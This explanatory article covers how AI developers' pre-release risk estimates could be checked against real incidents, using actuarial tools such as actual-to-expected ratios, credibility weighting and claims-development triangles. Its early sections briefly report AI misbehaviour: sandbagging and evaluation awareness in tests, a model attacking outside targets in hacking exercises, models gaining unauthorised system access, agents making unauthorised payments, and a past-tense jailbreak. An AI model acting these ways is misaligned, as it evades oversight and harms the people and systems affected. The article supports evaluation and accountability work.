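# Checking pre-deployment risk estimates for AI systems against realised incidents

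## What is a pre-deployment risk estimate, and what makes it checkable?

A pre-deployment risk estimate is a developer's statement, made before releasing an AI system, about how often the system will misbehave or how likely it is to contribute to harm. Developers publish these estimates in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which periodically assess the severe risks from a developer's models. Companies and governments rely partly on the tests behind these documents when deciding whether a model should be released.

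A risk estimate can be checked later only if its terms had a definite meaning when it was made. Suppose a developer writes in January that the risk of misuse is low, and by July some users have committed fraud with the model's help. The estimate may have been badly wrong, or it may have been sound, since a product with many millions of users will see some fraud even if the risk is low. Nobody can tell which unless the developer specified in January what "low" meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' pre-release decisions about which risks to accept (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

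Insurers face a similar problem when they set premiums, and they have routine methods for comparing expected claims with actual ones. These methods only work on estimates that could turn out to be wrong.

### Four forms of estimate

Most of the figures in a system card are test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a test of the new model in simulated office software, such as email and project management tools. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and testers counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. Under the instructions that users get by default, the rate was 3.0%, compared with 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

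A developer may also judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI had judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High. In November 2026, it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did but GPT-6.2 Sol did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). These judgements are about what a model can do and don't estimate how often incidents will occur. One convincing demonstration of a capability could overturn a finding of "not reached", but a year without incidents could not confirm it, since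 perhaps nobody tried to use the model that way.

A risk estimate can be a level expressed in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its risk rating for misalignment (behaviour contrary to what people intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels show that the estimated risk rose, but not by how much.

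A rate forecast predicts how many events will occur per unit of use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step of each one in simulation. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about 63 per 100,000 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks, or about 135 per 100,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that this method, called deployment simulation, is attractive because a developer can repeat the same measurement on real traffic after release. OpenAI treats the Astra figures mainly as a comparison between the two models and cautions that they apply more to use inside the company than to use by customers, whose tasks differ.

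### Incidents, exposure and safeguards

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or someone's misuse of the system, caused harm or breached a stated limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for instance because a monitor stopped an agent that was about to delete a customer's files.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a system to cause harm, but systems can also cause harm without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. The distinction matters for forecasting because the amount of misuse depends on how many people attempt it and how hard they try, whereas the number of failures without ill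 intent depends more on the number and kind of ordinary tasks.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred, such as conversations or agent tasks. A hundred incidents in a million conversations is a rate of 10 per 100,000, while the same number in a hundred million conversations is a rate of 0.1 per 100,000.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, such as refusals, filters and account bans. In the Claude incidents, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' protections against hacking. The incidents would therefore count against a claim that the developer's own testing was safe, but not against a forecast about customers' conversations with all protections running.

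### Why a test score predicts no incident rate

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One reason is that many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, which inflates its score. In experiments, some models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

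A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly in use. The review cites an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. More direct evidence comes from a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Test designers also cannot foresee every use. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training.

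GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a score depends on the set-up. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The rate in use would depend on how customers word their own instructions, so neither figure is the "true" rate.

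A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, given this awareness and the short testing period.

Even a perfectly sound test would leave two quantities missing. A score gives the share of test items on which a model fails. To get from there to an incident rate, one must know how often situations like those in the test arise in ordinary use, and how many of the failures the safeguards stop. Take the 3.0% from the office simulation and suppose, purely for illustration, two values for each unknown:

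| Share of real tasks that resemble the test | No further safeguard | A safeguard that stops 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 per 100,000 tasks | 0.3 per 100,000 tasks |
| 1 in 50 | 60 per 100,000 tasks | 6 per 100,000 tasks |

The same score is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 200, and the table leaves out kinds of failure that the test did not include. OpenAI built several of the card's test sets from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. These error rates are useful for seeing whether a new model does better than an old one on hard cases.

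### Five conditions for a checkable estimate

An estimate is checkable if two people with access to the same records would agree on whether it came true. That takes five things.

- **A defined event.** In OpenAI's simulation, a severity-3 flag stands for misbehaviour "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as disabling a monitoring system. Reviewers may still disagree at the edges, but much less than they would about "misalignment".
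- **A defined exposure.** The estimate must name the product, the users and the unit of counting. A rate per conversation and a rate per agent task are different quantities, and employees' coding tasks are not customers' coding tasks.
- **A period.** Risk changes after release even if the model does not, because users find new ways of prompting it. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, recalls that users got round GPT-4's restrictions shortly after its release. He adds that GPT-3 improved markedly on many tasks once people discovered that they could prompt it to reason in steps.
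- **A fixed way of measuring.** For the Astra card, OpenAI widened the categories of misalignment that its monitor tracks from 6 to 11. Running the same monitor on both models kept that comparison fair. Setting the new count beside one from an older card would mix a change in the models with a change in the measurement.
- **The safeguards assumed.** In the office simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval, and 7.4% with it. A forecast that does not state which of these conditions applies could be right or wrong at the same time.

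The statement "misuse risk is low" meets none of the five. It can be repaired one step at a time, here with invented figures:

1. Name the event: "The model will rarely write a ready-to-send message that impersonates a bank."
2. Add the exposure, which also forces a number: "It will do so in 5 of every 100,000 conversations in the consumer app."
3. Add the period: "from 1 January to 31 March 2027."
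4. Fix the measurement: "An automated classifier, unchanged since release, will screen a random sample of one million conversations, and trained reviewers will confirm each flag."
5. State the safeguards: "The refusals, output filter and account bans of release day will stay in force."

The developer has now predicted about 50 confirmed cases in the sample. A count of 47 would fit the forecast well, while 150 would show that it was far too low. If the developer tightens its filter in February, the forecast applies only to the weeks before the change, so cases before and after it have to be counted separately.

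The more precise statement covers only one kind of fraud in one product. It does not cover whether anybody lost money, and it leaves out every message that the classifier fails to flag. A developer would need many such statements to replace the single word "misuse", and some of the most serious possible harms still could not be stated this way because they are too rare to count. Even so, an outsider can use a few narrow forecasts with known results to help judge the developer's broader claims.

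### Grading a set of forecasts

Some estimates give a probability instead of a rate, such as a 10% chance of a certain kind of incident within a quarter. One outcome cannot show whether such a forecast was good, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The natural check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a developer makes 50 forecasts of 10%, about five of the events should occur.

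Calibration alone is a weak standard. If six of 20 product launches lead to an incident, a forecaster who gives every launch a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though the estimates don't distinguish risky launches from the others. A second forecaster gives ten of the launches a 10% chance, and one of them has an incident. She gives the other ten a 50% chance, and five of them do. She is equally well calibrated, but her estimates are far more useful because they show which launches are riskier.

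A scoring rule measures that difference. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.17.

The Brier score is also *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a developer privately believes that the chance of an incident is 10%. Reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Reporting a reassuring 2% gives 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.096, and reporting 30% gives 0.130. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but the 2% report's is only slightly higher. For rare events, many people therefore prefer the logarithmic score, which is also proper.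 When an event happens, its penalty is larger the closer the stated probability was to zero, and it has no upper limit.

Chan, writing at the research organisation GovAI, proposes grading developers in a similar way, before any deployment data exist. A regulator would build a wider set of new tests based on those a developer had submitted, and describe the new tests to the developer without letting it run them. The developer would predict whether its model would succeed at each task, and the regulator would compare the predictions with the results. Accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions would suggest that the developer understands its model poorly, and the regulator could ask for more testing or block the release.

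A bad result in this exercise would be more informative than a good one. Someone who cannot predict further tests probably cannot predict real use either, but someone who can may still get real use wrong because of the evaluation gap. Chan doubts that the exercise would be worth doing, since running more tests might give as much reassurance.

He also raises an incentive problem. Underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities can do more damage than overestimating them, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more heavily, but developers would then have reason to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, if the regulator triples the penalty whenever the event occurs, the developer who believes the chance is 10% gets its best expected score by reporting 25%.

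## How do actuaries compare actual claims with expected ones?

Life insurers set premiums using assumed death rates and regularly check those rates against actual deaths. Actuaries call this check an experience study. It compares the number of events in a chosen population and period with the number expected for the same exposure. Its main result is the actual-to-expected ratio (A/E), which is observed events divided by expected events. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was right on average. For example, if the forecast is 50 bank-impersonation messages and reviewers confirm 47, the A/E is 0.94.

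The practice goes back to the 17th century, when the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to analyse annuities (Dunscombe and Zaidlin, *Experience Studies*, 2014). Insurers now run similar studies of many events, including disability claims and cancelled policies, but deaths are the easiest to track because they happen only once per person.

### Choosing the population and cleaning the data

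The actuary first decides which group to study and over what period. Several years of data can reveal trends. The actuary then divides the group into cells, such as non-smoking women who bought a policy at 45 and are now in its third year. A single study can have thousands of cells, according to *Experience Study Calculations* (Atkinson and McGarry, 2016), a manual for the Society of Actuaries. Life insurers check applicants' health, so recent buyers tend to be healthier than other people of the same age. Insurers therefore usually separate policy years.

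Cleaning the data is often the slowest step. Insurers may keep policies and claims in separate systems, and the actuary has to match every claim to a policy in the study. Otherwise the count of deaths would include people who are missing from the exposure.

Old records can also be misleading. When American insurers began charging smokers more, they added a field for smoking status to their databases. Many marked all their existing customers as smokers, while others marked them all as non-smokers. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2019 Individual Life Insurance Mortality Experience Report* (2024) therefore disregards the field for policies issued before 1981.

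A new collector supplied that report's data for 2018 and 2019, which covered 16 more companies than the data for the previous two years. To check whether the change of collector had distorted the results, the actuaries compared the old and new data, first for all companies and then for only those that appeared in both sets. They also trained a machine-learning model to predict deaths, with the collector's identity as one input. That input generally had about as much predictive power as random noise.

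### Counting exposure

Mortality studies measure exposure in life-years. A person observed for one year contributes one life-year. The denominator of the death rate has to include survivors because they were also at risk of dying.

Leaving out employers without claims can badly distort the result, as a disability insurance study shows. One test in *Group LTD Credibility Study* (Correia and Khan, 2018) could only use employers with at least one past claim, which removed about 60,000 of 71,000 policies among the smallest employers. For the remainder, claims cost an average of 3.75% of payroll, compared with about 0.6% in a later test that included employers without claims.

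Atkinson and McGarry show how to calculate exposure for three pensioners who all turned 65 in 2010:

- **Life A** survives the whole four-year study and contributes 4 life-years.
- **Life B** dies at 66, less than five months after his birthday. He contributes one year for age 65 and, by convention, a full year for age 66.
- **Life C** leaves the study 110 days after turning 67. She contributes two full years and 110/365 of a third, or 2.301 life-years.

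Together they contribute 8.301 life-years and one death. Life C's exposure stops when she leaves because the insurer would not learn of her death after that. Life B gets a full year so that the death rate doesn't depend on when in the year people die and can never exceed 1. This method implies that the risk of death falls slightly during each year of age, when it usually rises. The resulting error is normally small because few people leave.

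### From exposure to A/E

To find the expected number of deaths, the actuary multiplies the exposure in each cell by the death rate assumed for it. Dunscombe and Zaidlin give the example of a man who bought his policy at 40 and is now in its eighth year. The table they use has a death rate of 0.00279 for such men, so half a year of exposure adds 0.5 × 0.00279 = 0.001395 expected deaths. The actuary adds up these amounts over all policies to get the expected total.

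The choice of table determines what the study tests. If an insurer uses the rates it assumed when setting premiums, the A/E shows whether those rates were a good forecast. If it uses an industry table, the A/E shows how its customers' claims compare with those of other insurers' customers.

The actuary then counts the actual deaths, adding an estimate for those not yet reported. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 life-years of exposure and assumed 8 deaths per 1,000 life-years, so it expected 80 deaths. If it observed 100, its actual-to-expected (A/E) ratio is 100/80 = 1.25.

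Actuaries often calculate a second ratio that weights each death by the size of the policy, since a few large claims can cost more than many small ones. In the individual life report, the ratio by amount was lower than the ratio by count, and the gap widened from 13% to 17% between 2012 and 2019. People with large policies tend to be wealthier and live longer, and insurers examine their health more thoroughly.

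### Errors that cancel

An overall A/E near 1 can hide large errors in both directions. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute and LIMRA's *Group Life 2024 Experience Study Report* (2024) covers life insurance that people get through their employers. (LIMRA is a research and trade association for the financial services industry.) The study compared deaths from 2013 to 2021 with the rates found in an earlier study. It drew on 16 insurers and more than 186,000 life insurance claims, according to Hilton (2025), in *Mortality shows improvement in new group life study*. These were the ratios by count for men whose employers paid for the cover:

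| Age | A/E |
|---|---|
| 25–29 | 1.22 |
| 35–39 | 1.26 |
| 45–49 | 1.15 |
| 55–59 | 1.05 |
| 65–69 | 1.01 |
| 70 or older | 0.67 |
| All ages | 0.94 |

The old rates were much too low for men in their thirties and much too high for men over 70. An insurer who looked only at the total might conclude that all the rates were about 6% too high.

This matters when the mix of customers changes. Suppose an insurer expects half its deaths among men aged 35–39 and half among those over 70. With the ratios above, its overall A/E would be 0.97. If it then attracted enough younger customers that the younger group made up 80% of expected deaths, the ratio would rise to 1.14 even though nobody's risk had changed.

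A change in the mix of policyholders can also look like a trend in mortality. In the years before the pandemic, the A/E for individual life insurance in the United States fell by about 0.5% to 2% in most years, which suggests that policyholders were living longer. Wurzburger, Holland and Shaughnessy, in *Insights from Recent and Upcoming SOA Experience Studies*, report that the fall was smaller after they controlled for policy size and the health class insurers had assigned, so part of the apparent improvement came from insurers having more low-risk customers.

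### Testing for chance

The more finely an actuary splits the data, the fewer deaths there are in each cell, and the more the ratios of actual to expected deaths vary by chance. If deaths are independent and each person's risk is small, the number of deaths approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With 80 expected deaths, the standard deviation is about 8.9, so 100 deaths is about 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number. If the assumed rates were right, the chance of 100 or more deaths would be about 1.7%.

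A confidence interval shows how wrong the rates might be. The chance of seeing 100 deaths or more would be 2.5% if the true expected number were 81.4, and the chance of seeing 100 or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 121.6. Dividing these two limits by the 80 expected deaths gives a 95% interval for the A/E of about 1.02 to 1.52. The insurer therefore has fairly good evidence that its assumed rates were too low, but the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52% higher. With ten times as much data and the same ratio, the interval would shrink to about 1.17 to 1.33.

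The interval can be too narrow because deaths are not fully independent. A bad influenza season kills many people at once, and Wurzburger and colleagues show that insured deaths rose and fell with influenza in the general population. Actuaries who check 40 cells should also expect about two to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, even if every assumed rate is right.

### Deciding how far to revise the assumption

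An A/E of 1.25 does not mean that the insurer should raise its assumed death rate by 25%. Some of the excess may be chance, and the original rate may rest on far more data than these 100 deaths. Actuaries therefore use a weighted average of the two. Credibility, usually written Z, is the weight from 0 to 1 that they give to the group's own experience:

revised ratio = Z × observed ratio + (1 − Z) × prior ratio

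Here the prior ratio is 1, since the insurer would otherwise keep its existing rates.

The classical method begins with the number of claims that would justify full weight, or Z = 1. A common standard is that the observed count should have a 90% chance of being within 5% of its true expected value. The required number follows in four steps:

1. A Poisson count with mean n has a standard deviation of √n, which is 1/√n as a fraction of the mean.
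2. For large n the distribution is close to normal, so 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.
3. The standard therefore requires 1.645/√n to be at most 0.05.
4. This gives n ≥ (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

A smaller group's experience gets partial weight, Z. Multiplying the experience by Z also multiplies its chance variation by Z, so the actuary picks the Z that reduces the variation to the same 5%. Solving Z × 1.645/√n = 0.05 gives the square-root rule, Z = √(n/1,082).

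For the insurer with 100 deaths, Z = √(100/1,082), or about 0.30. The revised ratio is 0.30 × 1.25 + 0.70 × 1, or about 1.08, and the assumed death rate rises from 8 to about 8.6 per 1,000.

This method is easy to use, but the American Academy of Actuaries' *Credibility Practice Note* (2008) says that the 5% and 90% are arbitrary and that every common justification of the square-root rule is flawed. Canadian guidance cited in the note uses a tolerance of 3% instead of 5%, which raises the requirement to 3,007 claims. The weight in the example would then fall to 0.18 and the revised ratio to 1.05.

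The note also describes another approach, in which the actuary keeps the existing table if the confidence interval for the A/E includes 1 and otherwise uses the value at one end of the interval. In the example, that would be 1.02 or 1.52, depending on how the insurer plans to use the ratio. An insurer that wants to be sure it can pay its death claims would have reason to choose 1.52.

Actuaries also use judgement when the past data come from a somewhat different product. In another of the note's examples, an actuary calculates a weight of 70% for a client's experience but lowers it to 60% because the new policy has an extra health class and is a type the client has not sold before. With that weight, the client's A/E of 1.10 gives a revised ratio of 1.06.

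### Bühlmann's formula

The classical method considers only how much a group's results vary by chance. It ignores how much groups really differ from each other, which affects how useful the wider average is. Bühlmann credibility, named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, takes account of both:

Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of data, such as life-years, and k is the chance variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the groups' true averages. Noisy results make k large, which reduces the weight on the group's own experience. That weight is higher when groups differ a lot, because k is then small and the overall average is a poor guide to any one group. The weight is one half when n equals k.

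In the worked example, the chance variance per life-year is about 0.008 × 0.992 = 0.0079. The variation between insurers is unknown, so the table below uses three invented values:

| Typical difference between insurers' true death rates (standard deviation) | k, in life-years | Z | Revised A/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,600 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 12,400 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 0.76 | 1.19 |

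The same 100 deaths justify a much larger revision if insurers are known to differ widely.

The choice of k, which determines how much weight the outside evidence gets, also matters when there have been no claims at all. The practice note gives the example of an insurer that has sold a million policies without a claim, although similar insurance elsewhere has about one claim per 1,000 policies. Under the square-root rule, zero observed claims would give the insurer's own record zero weight, so it would go on expecting 1,000 claims from its next million policies. Bühlmann's formula gives an expected total of about 1 claim with k = 1,000 policies and about 91 with k = 100,000.

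Actuaries can estimate k if they have data from several groups. In one of the note's examples, 21 of 1,000 people died in one group and 69 of 2,000 in another. The estimated k is about 420, so the smaller group's own death rate gets a weight of 0.70 and its estimated rate moves from 2.1% to about 2.4%. Two groups provide very little evidence, though, and the usual estimate of the variance between groups can even be negative.

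### Why insurers pool their data

At 8 deaths per 1,000 life-years, an insurer needs about 135,000 life-years of data to reach 1,082 deaths. It needs that many deaths in every cell to which it wants to give full weight, which takes more life-years where death rates are lower. Few companies have enough customers for this, so competitors pool their records. The individual life report, for instance, used about 4.55 million claims from up to 107 companies. Each insurer can also weigh its own results against the wider average from a pooled study.

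LIMRA's *Experience Studies Enter a New Era for Life Insurance* (2025) reports that some industry studies relied on data more than ten years old, and that regulators had begun moving towards compulsory data collection. In late 2021, LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries Research Institute agreed to run studies together, and they now aim to use no data older than five years. More than 30 insurers have promised data, and for many of the studies they represent nearly 80% of existing business. According to Wurzburger and colleagues, 35 insurers that provide data subscribed to the programme for 2025 and at least 36 for 2026.

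The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2009-2023 Term Conversion Study* (2026) used data from 17 insurers, covering 63.6 million policy-years of term insurance and more than 600,000 conversions. Term insurance covers a fixed number of years, and many policies let customers convert to permanent cover without a new health check. This option is most valuable to people whose health has got worse. In the tenth year of ten-year policies, when cover at the original price is about to end, customers converted 4.9% of the insured amount. Smokers' conversion rate that year was about 2 percentage points higher than non-smokers'.

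To isolate the effect of conversion, the actuaries divided the A/E of converted policies by the A/E of similar policies that had not converted. In the study's hypothetical example, the converted policies have 363 deaths against 201 expected, a ratio of 1.81. The others have 26,662 deaths against 28,216 expected, a ratio of 0.94. The first ratio divided by the second is 1.91, so mortality relative to the table is almost twice as high among those who converted. If the table is too high or too low by the same percentage for both groups, the error cancels out.

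People who converted late in their term had higher mortality relative to the table than those who converted early, and this gap seems to have grown since an earlier study. The A/E was 21% lower than in that study for early converters and 8% higher for late converters. But the ratios are not directly comparable, because the earlier study used a mortality table from 2008 and the new one used a table from 2015. A change of table can change the expected number of deaths, and therefore the A/E, even if death rates stay the same.

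A change in definitions caused a similar problem. The share of customers who let their policies lapse in the tenth year fell from 60.4% to 47.5%, but some of the fall may be because the new study counted lapses within 60 days of a conversion as conversions.

### Does past experience predict future experience?

Giving weight to a group's past claims makes sense only if they help predict later ones. Correia and Khan tested this for long-term disability insurance, which replaces part of employees' pay when they are too ill to work. They used 300,020 claims from 14 insurers between 2004 and 2011, and compared each employer's claim costs in one period, usually three years, with its costs in the next two.

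They also looked for the weight that would have produced the best forecasts. For each employer they combined its own past costs with a standard rate based on the whole industry, trying weights from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of the results, with errors as average percentages:

| Life-years in the first period | Correlation between periods | Error using own past costs only | Best weight on own past costs | Error at best weight |
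|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–499 | 0.20 | 185% | 10% | 153% |
| 1,000–1,999 | 0.61 | 149% | 30–40% | 72% |
| 5,000–7,499 | 0.75 | 60% | 50–70% | 42% |
| 10,000–19,999 | 0.82 | 49% | 60–70% | 32% |
| 30,000–39,999 | 0.77 | 26% | 90% | 24% |

The pattern broadly supports credibility theory, since larger employers' own histories deserved more weight. But the correlation rose quickly up to about 5,000 life-years, then mostly levelled off. When Correia and Khan used past costs alone, the average error never fell below 26%, even for employers so large that most insurers would have given their experience full weight.

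Random variation in the number of claims cannot explain all of this. Employers with 30,000 to 39,999 life-years had about 147 claims each in the first period. If their underlying claim rate had stayed the same, Poisson variation would have produced an average error of only about 10%. Differences in the size of benefits add to the error, but Correia and Khan suggest that some of it may come from "experience drift", or changes over time in the industry or in a company's practices.

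Another of their tests supports this explanation. For employers with 5,000 to 7,499 life-years, one year's costs had a correlation of 0.81 with costs in the next two years, and 0.59 when four years passed in between. Correia and Khan excluded employers whose insurance plan changed during the study, so drift may well be greater in ordinary business.

They also warn of modelling bias, the difference between the true expected cost and the cost a model produces. Their standard rate, for example, did not account for employees' age or sex because the data did not include them. An employer with an unusually old workforce could therefore have more claims than expected year after year, and collecting more claims data would not correct the standard rate.

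## How do actuaries revise estimates when claims arrive late?

Life insurers usually learn of a death fairly quickly, but someone injured by a faulty product or a surgeon's mistake may not claim for years. If an actuary counts claims soon after a period ends, the count will be too low and the original estimate will look too high. Counts of AI incidents can have the same problem, since some incidents come to light months after they happen.

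*Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives the example of an insurer whose customers had four accidents in 2005. At the end of that year the insurer knew of three, which it valued at $1,500 in total. The fourth happened in October, but nobody reported it until the following May. The insurer first valued this claim at $1,000, then raised it to $1,200 and later to $1,500. By the end of 2008 the total for the 2005 accidents had risen to $3,020, almost entirely because of the late claim.

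Actuaries use the term "development" for the change in the known total for a past period as late reports arrive and the insurer revalues old cases. A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for claims that have happened but are not yet fully paid. Part of it covers claims that are incurred but not reported (IBNR), which have happened but which the insurer does not yet know about. Many actuaries also count expected increases in the cost of known claims as IBNR, a broader meaning that Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued for in *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972).

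How quickly claims develop depends on the type of insurance. For private cars in the United States, Friedland estimates that insurers know roughly 77% of the final cost by the end of the year in which the accidents happen, and 95% two years later. Some medical malpractice and workplace injury claims take more than 15 years to settle.

### The development triangle

To estimate how many claims are still to come, actuaries look at how earlier years grew. They arrange the data in a development triangle, in which each row is an accident year (the year when the events happened) and each column is an age, counted from the start of that year. The figures in this invented example are total numbers of claims reported so far:

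| Accident year | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Two | 120 | 180 | |
| Three | 110 | | |

It is now the end of year three. The chain-ladder method assumes that the younger years will grow in the same proportions as the older ones:

1. Between 12 and 24 months, year one grew from 100 to 150 and year two from 120 to 180, so the factor is 1.5 in both cases.
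2. Between 24 and 36 months, year one grew from 150 to 165, a factor of 1.10.
3. If no claims arrive after 36 months, year one's final total, which actuaries call the ultimate, is 165.
4. Year two's ultimate is 180 × 1.10 = 198.
5. Year three's ultimate is 110 × 1.5 × 1.10 = 181.5.
6. IBNR is the difference between the ultimates and the claims known so far: (198 − 180) + (181.5 − 110) = 89.5.

The insurer knows of 455 claims and expects about 545 in total. Around 80% of the claims it still expects are from year three, because that is the most recent year.

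Real factors differ from year to year, so the actuary has to choose an average. An average over only recent years makes the estimate more responsive to change but less stable than an average over more years. Friedland notes that actuaries with the same data often choose different factors, and that the differences can be large.

The oldest years strongly influence the estimates for later years. In the example, year one provides the only evidence about growth after 24 months. If it had reached 180 claims instead of 165, the second factor would be 1.20, and the ultimates for years two and three would rise by a combined 34.5 claims. Bornhuetter and Ferguson call this a snowballing effect. The assumption about growth after 36 months also affects the estimate for every year. If totals grew by another 5% after that point, IBNR would be about 117 instead of 89.5.

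### Checking the estimate a year later

At the end of year four, the actuary can compare the new totals with the predictions, a regular check called a reserve development review. Suppose the total for year two has reached 198, as expected. The total for year three should have reached 110 × 1.5 = 165 but has reached 190, so the insurer received 80 new claims when it expected 55.

In 1973 the actuary Hugh White described a similar problem, which Friedland reprints. Reported claims are 8% higher than they should be at this stage. Should the actuary reduce the IBNR estimate, leave it alone or increase it? In the example the excess is 15%, and before the review the actuary expected 16.5 more claims after 24 months. White's three answers would give these results:

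| Interpretation | Claims still to come | Ultimate for year three |
|---|---|---|
| Claims are arriving sooner, so reduce IBNR by the excess | 0 | 190 |
| The excess was chance, so leave IBNR unchanged | 16.5 | 206.5 |
| The original estimate was too low, so raise IBNR in proportion | 19 | 209 |

White considered all three reasonable but none satisfactory without further investigation. An actuary would look at four possible causes.

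**Chance.** If claims are independent and 55 was the right expectation, the probability of 80 or more is about 0.1%. But the 55 is an estimate based on little data. In years one and two, 110 of the 330 claims known at 24 months had arrived during the second 12 months. In year three, 80 of 190 did. If the true proportion had not changed, the probability of an increase at least this large would be about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still a possible one. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), the American standard for these estimates, distinguishes process risk, the variation that remains even if the true rates are known, from parameter risk, the risk that the rates used are wrong. The actuary would also check whether a single event, such as a large storm, caused many of the claims, because they would then not be independent.

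Customers may be reporting claims faster, for example because the insurer introduced an online claims form. The actuary can check this by comparing the dates of accidents with the dates when customers reported them. Faster reporting could not explain the whole excess, because the 190 claims already exceed the 181.5 that the insurer expected in total.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson warn that a combined triangle can mislead when the mix of business changes, for example if personal and commercial car insurance grow at different speeds. Suppose that between 12 and 24 months, personal claims always grow by a factor of 1.25 and commercial claims by a factor of 2. Year two began with 80 personal and 40 commercial claims, which became 100 and 80, or 180 in total. If year three began with 40 personal and 70 commercial claims, these would become 50 and 140, or 190 in total. The combined total would then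 have grown by a factor of 1.5 in year two and about 1.73 in year three, even though neither type of claim developed differently from before. An actuary can detect the change in mix by making a separate triangle for each product, as long as each has enough claims.

If the other checks find nothing, the factor of 1.5 was probably too low. Including year three raises the average to 520/330, or about 1.58, which the actuary could use for year four. How far to move towards the new figure again depends on credibility.

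Prices may need to change too. Friedland describes how an insurer that underestimates its unpaid claims may cut its prices because past business looks more profitable than it was. The lower prices attract customers, and the insurer then loses money on more policies.

### Using a prior estimate for young years

The chain-ladder method is very sensitive to the first few reports. Ten extra claims reported in year three's first 12 months would have raised the estimate of that year's final total by 16.5 claims. For types of insurance where claims are paid slowly, the factor applied to early payments can exceed 10, so one unusual claim can distort the estimate.

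The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method avoids this by using a prior estimate for the claims that have not yet arrived. The prior usually comes from the amount of business sold and the claims expected on it. Suppose the insurer expected 160 claims for year three when it set its prices:

1. The chain-ladder factors imply that 1/1.65, or 60.6%, of claims arrive within 12 months.
2. The other 39.4% are still to come. Applied to the prior, this gives 0.394 × 160, or about 63 claims.
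3. Adding the 110 claims already reported gives an ultimate of about 173.

Ten extra early claims would now raise the estimated ultimate by only ten. The result equals a weighted average of the chain-ladder estimate and the prior: 0.606 × 181.5 + 0.394 × 160 ≈ 173. The weight on the prior falls as the year gets older, to only 9% at 24 months. With 190 claims reported by then, the method gives 204.5, close to the chain-ladder estimate of 209.

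Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend the method for new types of insurance and for thin or volatile data. In their own example, which also has a factor of 1.65, the insurer knows of $4.25 million in claims for the latest year and had expected $7.6 million in total. Their method gives an IBNR of $2.99 million, which is higher than the chain ladder's $2.76 million because the expected total is higher than the chain-ladder ultimate.

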